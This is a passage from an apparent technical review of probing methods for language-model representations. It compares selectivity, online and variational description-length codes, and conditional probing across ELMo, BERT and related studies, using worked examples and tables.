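Alice can also avoid sending weights. In the *online* or *prequential* code, she and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. She sends a small first block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on that block, and since they start from the same weights and use the same data, they get the same probe. Alice uses it to send the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every label.

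If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the codelength is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

This example uses 1,000 labels with two possible values, in blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Each of the first 100 labels takes one bit to encode. The table compares a representation from which the probe learns quickly with one from which it learns slowly. Losses are in bits per label.

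| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Fast learning: loss, cost | Slow learning: loss, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.0, 100 bits | 1.0, 100 bits |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 0.5, 50 bits | 0.9, 90 bits |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.3, 60 bits | 0.6, 120 bits |
| 401–1,000 | first 400 | 0.2, 120 bits | 0.2, 120 bits |
| Total | | 330 bits | 430 bits |

Both probes reach the same final loss, so comparing them only at the end of training would show no difference. The slow probe's 100 extra bits come entirely from the second and third blocks. *Compression*, the length of the uniform code divided by the probe's codelength, is 3.0 for the fast probe and 2.3 for the slow one.

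The online code has no separate term for the probe, but Voita and Titov derive one. They train a probe on all the labels and take its total loss as the data codelength, because Bob would need that many bits to recover the labels if he already had the weights. They attribute the remaining bits to the probe. If that final probe had an average loss of 0.2 bits per label on all 1,000 labels, the data codelength would be 200 bits in both cases, leaving 130 bits for the probe in the fast case and 230 in the slow one.

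In the experiments, the first block holds 0.1% of the dataset, and the blocks then roughly double in size until the last, which holds half of it. Alice therefore sends half the labels with a probe trained on the other half. Large blocks waste some bits because the probe can't learn from new labels until the block ends. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) avoid this in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* by updating the probe after every small batch and replaying older examples so that it doesn't forget them.

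The online codelength also depends on the order in which Alice sends the labels. Li and colleagues shuffled one image dataset five times and got an average score of 55,906 with a standard deviation of 134. The networks ranked just above and below scored 50,969 and 60,549, so the order made no difference to the ranking there.

Both codes give an upper limit on the minimum description length, not the minimum itself, because another code might let Alice send a shorter message.

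### Real tags against random tags

Voita and Titov built on Hewitt and Liang's code and data, with the same version of ELMo. Their main results use the default MLP-2, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. They report accuracy on the test set instead of the development set, so some numbers differ slightly from those in the previous section. Each table cell gives the result for the real tags first, then the result for the control task's random tags.

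| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe predicts random control tags more accurately than real ones, for a selectivity of −2.6. Layer 0 has only one vector for each word type, which is enough to determine a control tag but not a real tag that changes with the sentence. The probe's 93.7% accuracy on real tags is only a little above what the most-frequent-tag rule achieves.

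Codelength ranks the two tasks in the opposite order. With the variational code, the real tags take 163 kilobits and the random tags take 267. Layer 0 groups similar words together, so a fairly simple rule covers most of the real tags, and the remaining codelength comes largely from ambiguous words. The random tags follow no rule, so whichever probe Alice uses, her message has to convey the tag the experimenter drew at random for each word type. No code can compress random draws below their entropy. With, say, 40,000 word types and four bits per draw, the draws alone would take 160 kilobits.

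Voita and Titov say that description length is correct here and accuracy is not. That is fair if the question is which labels are easier to extract. But accuracy correctly measures how reliably a probe predicts the labels, and a large probe with plenty of data can predict the random tags more reliably. The layer 0 result separates two of the meanings of "encodes" from the first section, since the random tags are more *recoverable* but the real ones are *easier to extract*.

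Voita and Titov also write that the control codes are at least twice as long as the real ones. In their table, the control codes are five to seven times as long on layers 1 and 2, but on layer 0 they are only 1.6 times as long with the variational code and 1.7 times with the online code. The control code gets longer from layer to layer, presumably because the upper layers mix a word with its context, which makes the word harder to identify.

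Even the random tags compress well, because a probe that has learned a word's control label can use it every time the word occurs. On layer 1 they take 470 kilobits, about an eleventh of the uniform code. (The paper's compression figures imply a uniform code of about 5,100 kilobits, slightly less than the 5,200 calculated from its token count.)

### What remains of the probe after pruning

The variational code starts from a probe with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The next table shows how many inputs, and how many units in each hidden layer, remain after training. The weight counts are calculated from those sizes and exclude bias terms.

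| ELMo layer | Real tags | Weights | Random tags | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 17,000 | 427–214–137 | 127,000 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 40,000 | 824–272–260 | 307,000 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 61,000 | 815–308–481 | 421,000 |

On layer 1, the probe for the real tags keeps about 2% of its original weights and still gets 97.7% of the tags right. It has fewer weights than a linear probe, which has roughly 46,000, but it also has two nonlinearities that a linear probe lacks. For random tags, training keeps about seven times as many weights on the top layer and seven to eight times as many on the others.

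Hewitt and Liang needed the control task to find how small a hidden layer could be, whereas the variational code reaches similar sizes with the real labels alone. Voita and Titov see their method as a more principled version of the earlier tuning. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the probe, they reduced the number of bits the variational code needs to describe its weights. When Zhang and Bowman cut the training data, they tested how fast a probe learns, which the online code measures.

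The tasks and layers in the table rank in the same order under both codes. Voita and Titov conclude that needing little data and needing only a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity in the data. The agreement surprised them because Blier and Ollivier had reported in 2018 that variational codes compressed image labels much worse than online codes did. Voita and Titov guess that this earlier result came from the particular variational method used in 2018, but they didn't test this.

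### Ten probes on the same layer

To see whether the results depended on the choice of probe, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten MLPs that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. These are the results on ELMo's layer 1, again with the real tags first.

| Probe, hidden units | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
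| MLP-1, 50 | 97.6 / 82.0 | 15.6 | 82 / 648 | 90 / 790 |
| MLP-1, 100 | 97.6 / 86.4 | 11.2 | 82 / 525 | 87 / 683 |
| MLP-1, 250 | 97.5 / 89.9 | 7.6 | 82 / 473 | 87 / 574 |
| MLP-1, 500 | 97.5 / 91.6 | 5.9 | 82 / 468 | 88 / 516 |
| MLP-1, 1,000 | 97.7 / 92.7 | 5.0 | 82 / 468 | 88 / 477 |
| MLP-2, 50 | 97.6 / 82.7 | 14.9 | 84 / 605 | 93 / 781 |
| MLP-2, 100 | 97.6 / 86.9 | 10.7 | 84 / 492 | 91 / 678 |
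| MLP-2, 250 | 97.7 / 90.3 | 7.4 | 84 / 470 | 91 / 582 |
| MLP-2, 500 | 97.8 / 92.1 | 5.7 | 84 / 470 | 93 / 547 |
| MLP-2, 1,000 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 5.6 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |

On this layer, the real tags have higher accuracy and shorter codelengths than the random tags in all ten settings. On layer 0, the random tags have higher accuracy in eight settings. The exceptions are the two probes with 50 hidden units, which are too small to score higher by memorising the random tags than by learning the real ones. The real tags still have shorter codelengths in all ten settings on layer 0, at 159 to 173 kilobits compared with 254 to 438 for the random tags, across both codes.

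Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is stable across settings and that experimenters don't need to search for a good probe. The table supports this for the real tags, but the control codes vary much more. On layer 1, the online code for random tags rises from 477 kilobits with the largest MLP-1 to 790 with the smallest. A small probe can't memorise every word's random tag, so Alice has to send extra bits for the labels it gets wrong. This never changes which task has the shorter code, but the gap between the two codelengths depends on the probe, as selectivity does.

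### Does a longer code go to the more expressive probe?

Codelength includes the bits needed to describe the probe, but Voita and Titov's ten settings give only weak evidence that it ranks simple probes above expressive ones, as selectivity does. The MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units has about twenty times as many weights as the one with 50, and its selectivity is a third as high. Yet the variational code for the real tags is 82 kilobits for both.

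A second hidden layer adds two or three kilobits to the variational code. The online code varies a little more, with 87 to 90 kilobits for the MLP-1 probes and 91 to 96 for the MLP-2 probes, but it doesn't consistently favour small probes either. Among the MLP-1 probes, the one with 50 units has the longest code. Voita and Titov repeated only the default setting with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be noise. In these experiments, the score varies far more between tasks than between probes. The largest gap between two probes on the real tags is nine kilobits, while the gap between real and random tags is at least 385 for every probe.

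With the variational code, a large probe can have a short codelength mostly because of pruning. The codelength depends on the weights that the probe ends up using, and a large probe that needs only a simple rule loses its spare units during training. Its selectivity is still low, because selectivity depends on how much the probe could memorise, whereas codelength on the real labels depends on how complicated a rule it needed for those labels.

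There is a way of measuring description length that takes unused capacity into account. Li and colleagues describe it in their review of the theory as the *normalised maximum likelihood* code:

$$L_{\text{NML}}(D \mid M) = -\log \frac{p\big(D \mid \hat\theta(D), M\big)}{\int p\big(z \mid \hat\theta(z), M\big)\, dz}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the model family $M$ assigns to the actual data $D$ when fitted to it as well as possible. The denominator sums this best-fit probability over every dataset $z$ that might have occurred. A family that can fit almost anything has a large denominator and so a long code. Control tasks are loosely similar, but they use a single random alternative instead of every possible dataset. The denominator is usually impossible to compute for neural networks, and neither of the codes that Voita and Titov use involves computing it.

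With the online code, an expressive probe scores worse only if it learns more slowly, and it can make up for that later. In the example with 1,000 labels, the slow learner fell 100 bits behind. If it ended with a loss of 0.18 bits per label instead of 0.2, it would recover only 12 bits over a last block of 600 labels. Over a last block of 6,000 it would recover 120, and its total would be shorter (1,390 bits against 1,410). The advantage of a simple probe is greatest when there are few labels and can vanish when there are many, even though the representation is the same.

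None of Voita and Titov's ten probes is linear, so their experiments leave out the comparison where selectivity made the biggest difference, between a linear probe and an MLP. Those two were almost equally accurate at tagging, but either could have the shorter code, because codelength also depends on the probabilities each probe assigns to the tags and on how quickly it learns.

Li and colleagues compared linear probes with MLPs by description length on image classification. They took 14 networks that turn an image into a vector and tested them on 19 datasets. For each network and dataset, they trained linear probes and MLPs with one to seven hidden layers, and mixed the predictions of all the probes into one online code. When a label arrives, each probe's weight in the mixture grows or shrinks according to the probability it gave that label. The method also spreads a small part of the total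 weight evenly over all the probes, so that a probe that started badly can recover.

The linear probe most often had the largest share in only 13 of the 266 combinations, all on datasets that the benchmark classes as natural images. For most natural images, an MLP with one hidden layer came first. For structured tasks, such as counting objects or estimating their distance, the preferred probe was often much deeper, sometimes with all seven hidden layers. Even on a set of 2,040 flower pictures, the linear probe came first for just two of the 14 networks, so the MLPs didn't need huge datasets to win.

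These are shares in a mixture, not separate codelengths for each probe, so they don't show how much better the MLPs did. Image networks may also lay out their information differently from language models. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that description length automatically favours simple probes. Li and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that experimenters no longer have to restrict the probe and can use the data to choose one, because the score already includes complexity. They also found that a mixture that assumes one probe is best throughout needed a much longer code than one that can switch between probes, because the best probe changes as the dataset grows.

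In one extreme case, Li and colleagues used a large set of medical images to compare a linear probe on a pretrained network with an entire network trained from scratch. The linear probe did better at first, but the network trained from scratch overtook it after about 150,000 images.

Selectivity and codelength can therefore rank the same pair of probes differently. The linear probes that Li and Subramani trained on newer language models had high selectivity, but we can't infer from this whether they would also have had shorter codes than the MLPs.

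### How researchers use codelength now

Recent studies mostly use codelength to compare properties, models or stages of training, and keep the kind of probe fixed. The largest, *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), is a benchmark covering 208 datasets and 59 language models, all with linear probes. *Holmes* ranks the models by ordinary scores such as F1 and uses compression and selectivity to check reliability. Average compression was 1.9, and datasets with higher scores tended to have higher compression (rank correlation 0.64) and higher selectivity (0.65).

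Waldis and colleagues regard these correlations as strong evidence for their main score. But the correlations are across datasets, and an easy dataset will score well on almost any measure, so they don't show that accuracy and codelength would rank two probes, or two models, in the same order. A compression of 1.9 is also hard to interpret without knowing how evenly the labels are distributed. If 90% of the examples in a two-label dataset have the same label, Alice can compress the labels about 2.1 times without using the representations. Voita and Titov mention this simpler code, which uses only the label frequencies, but they and most later researchers report compression against the uniform code.

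Papers define "compression" in two ways, one the inverse of the other. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform code by the online code, so higher is better. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the online code by the uniform code, so lower is better. The fast learner in the example above would score 3.0 by the first definition and 0.33 by the second.

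*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs of Pythia language models, compares the codelength with a random baseline instead. The ratio between them began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off after about 10,000. The probes' F1 scores followed much the same course, so here the two measures roughly agree on when a model learns a property. The ratio's final value depended on model size, with a clear divide at around 100 million parameters.

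The size of the first block can also affect the score. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses online coding to test methods that highlight which parts of a text a model relied on, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same set-up. The probe is a two-layer MLP trained first on 10% of the data, a hundred times the share that Voita and Titov started with. If Alice sends that first 10% with the uniform code, no representation can achieve a compression above 10, however clearly it encodes the labels. With the smaller first block, the real tags on ELMo's layer 1 reached 53. A large first block also hides differences in how quickly a probe learns from its first few examples, which would otherwise help the online code detect an easy property.

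*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines codelength with a control task to study Chronos, a time-series forecasting model. By its standard, a selective probe should shorten the code for the real task but do no better than the uniform code on the control task. This is reasonable when each example gets a fresh random label, because there is nothing to learn. It would be too strict for the original control tasks, in which each word keeps the same random tag and a probe can learn it. All ten of Voita and Titov's probes compressed those tags at least fivefold, including the most selective ones.

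## Do selectivity and description length agree on which layer or model is best?

Selectivity and codelength can be compared directly on ELMo's two contextual layers. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity for both layers, and Voita and Titov measured codelength for both in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. The table gives both sets of results for part-of-speech tagging.

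| Score | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags (%) | linear | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1 |
| Accuracy, random tags (%) | linear | 71.2 | 65.2 | |
| Selectivity | linear | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Variational code, real tags (kilobits) | MLP-2 | 85 | 103 | 1 |
| Variational code, random tags (kilobits) | MLP-2 | 470 | 612 | |
| Random-tag code minus real-tag code | MLP-2 | 385 | 509 | 2 |

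Layer 1 is better on accuracy and codelength, while layer 2 is better on selectivity. Voita and Titov don't subtract the real task's codelength from the control task's, but the difference can be calculated from their table, and it is larger for layer 2. The online code gives the same result, with differences of 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2. Layer 2 also has the larger difference for all ten MLPs they tried, under both codes.

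The two scores disagree here because selectivity subtracts a control and codelength doesn't, not because one counts correct answers and the other counts bits. Layer 1's accuracy is higher by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6.0 points on the random ones, so subtracting the control puts layer 2 ahead by 5.4 points. Layer 1's code is shorter by 18 kilobits for the real tags and 142 kilobits for the random ones, so the same subtraction puts layer 2 ahead by 124 kilobits.

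Accuracy barely separates the layers. When Voita and Titov repeated their experiment with different random seeds, layer 1 was more accurate with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%). The codelengths of the two layers differed clearly for all five seeds.

The amount of training data for the probe can also change which layer gives the best accuracy. Zhang and Bowman trained four bidirectional language models, similar to ELMo, on 1 to 63 million sentences. In every model, probes trained on all the labelled data tagged 0.2 to 0.4 points better from layer 2 than from layer 1, but probes trained on 1% of it tagged 0.3 to 0.5 points better from layer 1. The online code also counts a probe's losses when it has seen little data, so layer 1's advantage there would count in its favour.

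### Is layer 2 better at grammar or worse at words?

Hewitt and Liang explain the higher selectivity of layer 2 by how easily a probe can recognise words. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors at the bottom of the network, so a probe can identify the word more easily from it, which helps a lot with tagging. On this account, layer 1's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech. The control results fit this explanation, since random tags are harder to learn from layer 2 with every tagging probe that either paper tried.

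A layer can become more selective just by losing information. Suppose someone blurred the vectors of layer 1 so that a probe could still tell nouns from verbs but could no longer tell "cat" from "dog". Accuracy on the real tags would hardly change, but accuracy on the random tags would fall, so selectivity would rise even though the layer contained no more grammatical information than before. Higher selectivity makes it less likely that the probe succeeded by memorizing each word's tag, but it doesn't show that one layer has more grammatical information than another.

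Hewitt and Liang say that layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 with every probe and on both tasks. Their table has one exception, the bilinear probe for dependency edges, with a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Layer 1 is 5.2 points more accurate on the real edges and 4.7 points more accurate on the random attachments, so its selectivity is only half a point higher. That is too little to rank layer 1 first, but it does make the pattern weaker for syntax than for tagging. The MLP-1 probe fits their summary better, with a selectivity of −1.0 on layer 1 and 1.4 on layer 2.

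Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, tested the word-identity explanation directly. Researchers commonly subtract a probe's performance on the word-vector layer from its performance on the layer they are studying. This penalises a layer for losing any information the word vectors contained. Most words are unambiguous, so a layer that encoded tags only for the ambiguous words would score worse than the word vectors, even though it contained exactly the contextual information the researcher was looking for.

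Their solution is to give the word vector to both probes. If $B$ is the word vector and $\phi(X)$ is the representation under study, the score is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]),$$

where the square brackets join two vectors end to end and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that fills the empty space. Both probes can look up the word, so the difference measures only what the layer adds. Hewitt and colleagues measure performance by the probe's cross-entropy loss, so the score is in bits per label. Unlike a codelength, it includes no cost for the probe or for slow learning.

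With linear probes and the usual subtraction, ELMo's layer 1 contributed 0.20 bits about coarse part-of-speech tags and layer 2 0.16. When both probes had the word vector, layer 1 contributed 0.22 bits and layer 2 0.20. Layer 2 gained more, as the word-identity explanation predicts, but layer 1 stayed ahead. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical link between a word and its parent, the gap narrowed from 0.18 bits (0.99 against 0.81) to 0.13 (1.00 against 0.87). For named entities and sentiment, the gap hardly changed.

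Hewitt and Liang were therefore right that word identity inflates layer 1's lead in tagging, by roughly a factor of two. But selectivity overcorrects for this. When the word is available in both cases, layer 1 still has slightly more usable information about parts of speech, which matches the ranking by accuracy and codelength.

The choice of baseline matters for other questions too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) builds on conditional probing, but it chooses what information the baseline includes based on the scientific question instead of always using the word vectors. It also adds a ceiling, the best prediction that the full input allows, to show how much room there was for improvement.

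### Layer rankings in transformers

Hewitt and colleagues also probed RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with twelve layers. The usual method of subtracting a baseline score suggests that information about parts of speech declines in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already present in the word vectors declines, while the rest persists much deeper into the network. It also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but did not change the results for named entities and sentiment.

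Another way to remove word identity is to train and test on different words, so that a probe can't rely on words it has memorized. In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a probe tested this way on DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, tagged about 90% of words correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at around layer 3 and didn't fall in the upper layers. This fits the RoBERTa result, but because the two models differ, we can't tell how much of the stability came from testing on different words.

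In some experiments, selectivity ranks layers in the same order as accuracy, because control accuracy is almost the same at every layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied networks that track a hidden state through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control task gives each sequence the labels of another one, so a probe can't learn the answer from any word or position. Control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% across layers on the odd-or-even task, and was just as flat on the other tasks.

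Codelength avoids a problem with another popular way of locating information in a network. Many researchers train one probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and treat the layer with the largest weight as the most informative. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, point out that the weights also depend on the size of the vectors. In the transformer XLNet, the embedding layer's vectors are much smaller than those of the other layers, so the probe may give them a large weight just to compensate. An earlier study had concluded from such weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer to link expressions that refer to the same thing.

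Fayyaz and colleagues therefore probed each layer separately with the online code. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer $\ell$ by its compression $c^{(\ell)}$:

$$\bar{E}_c = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \cdot c^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell c^{(\ell)}}.$$

On the five tasks they tried, this centre of gravity was lower in XLNet than in BERT, and highest in ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another network has replaced. They suggest that BERT and XLNet lose some linguistic information at the top of the network, where they have to recover the input words, while spotting replaced words requires more awareness of context.

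They also report an F1 score for each model, and F1 and compression don't always rank the models the same way. ELECTRA is best on all five tasks by both measures, but the order of BERT and XLNet depends on the measure in two of them. For coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), XLNet has the higher F1 (91.34 against 91.17) and BERT the higher compression (4.58 against 3.97). For relations between nouns, such as the one between an instrument and its user, XLNet again has the higher F1 (82.07 against 80.63) and BERT the higher compression (3.04 against 2.97). These reversals can't be attributed to the choice of measure alone, because F1 comes from a mixture of all the layers and compression from the single best layer.

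### Trained networks against untrained ones

The most basic comparison between models is with a *random-model baseline*, the same probe trained on representations from an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probing and other methods can produce plausible findings about randomly initialised networks. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

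Zhang and Bowman had already found that probes on untrained networks do well. When trained on all the labelled data, an MLP probe on the first layer of an untrained LSTM tagged 93.8% of words correctly, compared with 97.0% for their best language model. On supertagging, which uses 1,327 very specific labels for a word's role in its sentence, the scores were 85.4% and 93.1%. Giving each word its most frequent label gets only 71.6% of the supertags right, so the untrained LSTM's first layer must contain a lot of usable information about neighbouring words.

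With 1% of the labelled sentences, the tagging accuracy of the untrained LSTM's first layer fell to 74.5%, below the most-frequent-tag rule (81.8%), while the best language model still reached 94.8%. Zhang and Bowman had trained eight *autoencoders*, networks that learn to reproduce their input sentence. The untrained LSTM's first layer was more accurate than the first layer of every autoencoder with all the labels, but less accurate than all eight with 1% of them.

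The untrained LSTM's first layer was also better than its second for tagging, by more than three points. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the lower layer may do better because of how deep LSTMs work, whatever they learn in training. Anyone who finds that a trained network's lower layer is better at tagging should therefore check whether the same is true of the untrained network.

Hewitt and Liang made an untrained baseline, Proj0, by running ELMo's trained word vectors through a bidirectional LSTM with random weights.

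| Representation | Tagging, linear | Tagging, MLP-1 | Edges, bilinear | Edges, MLP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 1.6 | 79.9 / −4.3 | 86.5 / −9.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 89.7 / 6.7 | 92.5 / −1.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 8.8 | 84.5 / 6.2 | 89.5 / 1.4 |

Each cell gives accuracy and then selectivity. With the MLP-1 probe, ELMo's layer 2 is no more accurate at tagging than Proj0, which has random weights, but it is much more selective with both tagging probes. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on layer 2 can't rely on word identity as much as probes on Proj0 can, and must be using something that ELMo learned. Probe accuracy supports this for dependency edges, where both of ELMo's layers beat Proj0 by at least three points. For tagging, part of the gap in selectivity arises because words are harder to recognise in layer 2, as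 in the comparison with layer 1.

### Seven tasks and two codes

Voita and Titov compared trained and untrained networks by codelength. To make the untrained network, they kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. The probe received the vectors for one or two marked spans of a sentence and predicted a label, such as the type of a phrase or the role of a noun in relation to a verb. Each table cell lists results for ELMo's layer 1, its layer 2 and the untrained network, in that order. The table gives only the untrained network's first layer because its two layers score almost the same.

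| Task | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 97.5 / 95.7 | 209 / 252 / 273 | 192 / 216 / 294 |
| Phrase types | 86.4 / 85.1 / 77.6 | 603 / 719 / 877 | 570 / 680 / 1,081 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 / 92.8 / 90.3 | 80 / 94 / 103 | 74 / 82 / 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 95.3 / 93.5 | 27 / 30 / 34 | 27 / 26 / 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 90.2 / 84.4 | 228 / 272 / 306 | 212 / 245 / 365 |
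| Coreference | 92.9 / 92.2 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 56.8 / 54.5 | 51 / 55 / 65 |
| Relations | 75.2 / 77.0 / 69.1 | 8.0 / 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 8.6 / 11.8 |

The trained network is more accurate than the untrained one on all seven tasks in this table, with either layer, even though Voita and Titov introduced their method partly because accuracy doesn't substantially favour trained networks. How large the difference looks depends on how you express it. In tagging, the gap between 97.8% and 95.7% looks small, but the probe on the untrained network makes almost twice as many mistakes, while its online code is only about one and a half times as long.

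The variational code has one exception, coreference on layer 2, where the code is 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the untrained network's second layer. With the online code, the trained network is clearly ahead, at 55 kilobits against 65. Voita and Titov write that the untrained network has longer codes, as expected, and don't discuss the exception. Pruning may explain it. In their appendix, the pruned probe on ELMo's layer 2 got 90.3% right, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary probe, while pruning did not lower the accuracy of the probe on the untrained network. The exception may therefore reflect how well the pruning method worked on this task more than it reflects ELMo.

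The two codes also disagree about ELMo's layers. The variational code is shorter for layer 1 on all seven tasks, but the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 on named entities (26 against 27 kilobits) and relations (8.6 against 8.8). Accuracy ranks the two layers in the same order as the online code on every task. Voita and Titov's statement that layer 2 is worse on all tasks is correct only for the variational code. The differences are small, but codelength was supposed to settle close comparisons like these.

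### Do biased test sets explain the near-ties?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) argue in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* that untrained networks come close to trained ones because the test sets are too easy to solve by lookup. If so, experimenters could fix the test sets and keep using accuracy.

They examined 17 datasets covering ten tasks, and compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialized versions of the same networks. For each network, they trained linear probes and MLPs with one hidden layer on the top layer's representations. They then removed the test items that a probe could answer by memorization and tested the probes again. These items made up 97.1% of the test items in the Penn Treebank's tagging data, but only 3.4% in the data on relations between nouns.

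The paper defines these items as ones that occur with only one label in the training data. This can't be right for tagging, because words with more than one possible tag make up over half of the running text in the treebank. The filter probably removed every word that occurs in the training data, which would leave about 1,600 unseen words out of a test set of nearly 57,000.

The next table shows MLP probe results for BERT and its untrained version. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report accuracy after filtering and the percentage drop, which together give the accuracy on the full test set.

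| Dataset | Items removed (%) | Full test set: trained / untrained | Filtered: trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, tagging | 97.1 | 97.1 / 82.9 | 84.3 / 48.8 |
| CoNLL 2003, named entities | 86.9 | 96.9 / 85.0 | 86.6 / 57.3 |
| Penn Treebank, dependency labels | 62.2 | 93.2 / 65.2 | 86.9 / 44.1 |
| Penn Treebank, is there an edge? | 68.0 | 90.1 / 82.2 | 86.7 / 80.1 |
| SemEval, relations | 3.4 | 65.5 / 26.1 | 65.0 / 26.0 |

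On tagging, named entities and dependency labels, filtering hurt the untrained network far more than the trained one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found a larger drop for untrained networks on 11 of 17 datasets, and on eight of those it was more than twice as large. This is good evidence that probes on untrained networks rely more on lookup.

But the results don't show that biased test sets caused the near-ties in earlier studies, because most of these datasets have no near-ties. BERT is already 14 points ahead of its untrained version on the full tagging test set. In the relations data, filtering removes almost nothing, and the gap is 39 points both before and after. The difference from earlier work more likely comes from the baseline. Voita and Titov, like Hewitt and Liang, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, which would bring the baseline closer to the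 trained model. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised all of BERT and probed the top of its twelve layers.

Filtering doesn't always separate RoBERTa from its untrained version either. In deciding whether a dependency edge connects two words in the treebank, a linear probe on filtered data got 63.9% right with RoBERTa and 64.2% with the untrained version. An MLP got 86.2% with RoBERTa and 81.2% with the untrained version. The near-tie seems to come from the linear probe being too weak for the task, since it received only the average of the two words' vectors.

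Ray Choudhury and Kalra also make a theoretical argument that description length may be unnecessary. For a well-behaved family of models with $p$ parameters, the cost of complexity for a large dataset of $n$ examples is approximately

$$K^* \approx \frac{p}{2}\log n.$$

Some ways of computing description length use a number of bits for the probe that depends on the number of parameters and examples, but not on the representations. If we apply the same kind of probe to a trained and an untrained network, both description lengths would include the same number of bits for the probe, so those bits couldn't help tell the networks apart.

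The approximation doesn't describe the codes that researchers compute. Voita and Titov's MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units has more weights than the treebank's training data has labels. The formula would put its complexity above 10,000 kilobits, but its entire variational code for ELMo's layer 1 is 82 kilobits. Their pruned probes for random tags also kept several times as many weights as those for real tags, so the number of bits needed to describe the probe does depend on the data. Even if that number were the same for both networks, the rest of the code would still be shorter for the network whose vectors allow better predictions.

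Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their claim to large datasets and say that it isn't a general criticism of description length. They don't compute codelengths, so their experiments can't show whether codelength would have ranked the networks differently. They do show that accuracy on unfamiliar words can reveal a difference that accuracy on familiar words understates. A filtered test set is easier to interpret than a codelength, but the experimenter has to know in advance what a probe could memorise. That is simple when the word alone determines the label, and much harder when a probe might memorise a combination of words or a topic.

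## Why not simply use the most accurate probe?

Selectivity, codelength and filtered test sets are all meant to discount what a probe learned from its own training labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary and that experimenters should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is.

### The best probe gives the tightest bound

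Researchers often say they want to know how much information a representation contains about a property. Information theory has a standard quantity for this, *mutual information*. If $T$ is the label and $R$ the representation, it is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode a label if you know only how common each label is. $H(T \mid R)$ is the average if you also have the representation and know the true probability of each label given that representation.

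Nobody knows those true probabilities, $p(t \mid r)$, but a trained probe supplies an estimate of them, $q(t \mid r)$. The probe's average loss in bits is the cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$. Because $\log p = \log q + \log (p/q)$,

$$H(T \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(t \mid r)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\Big] = H_q(T \mid R) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The probe's loss is therefore never smaller than $H(T \mid R)$, which gives

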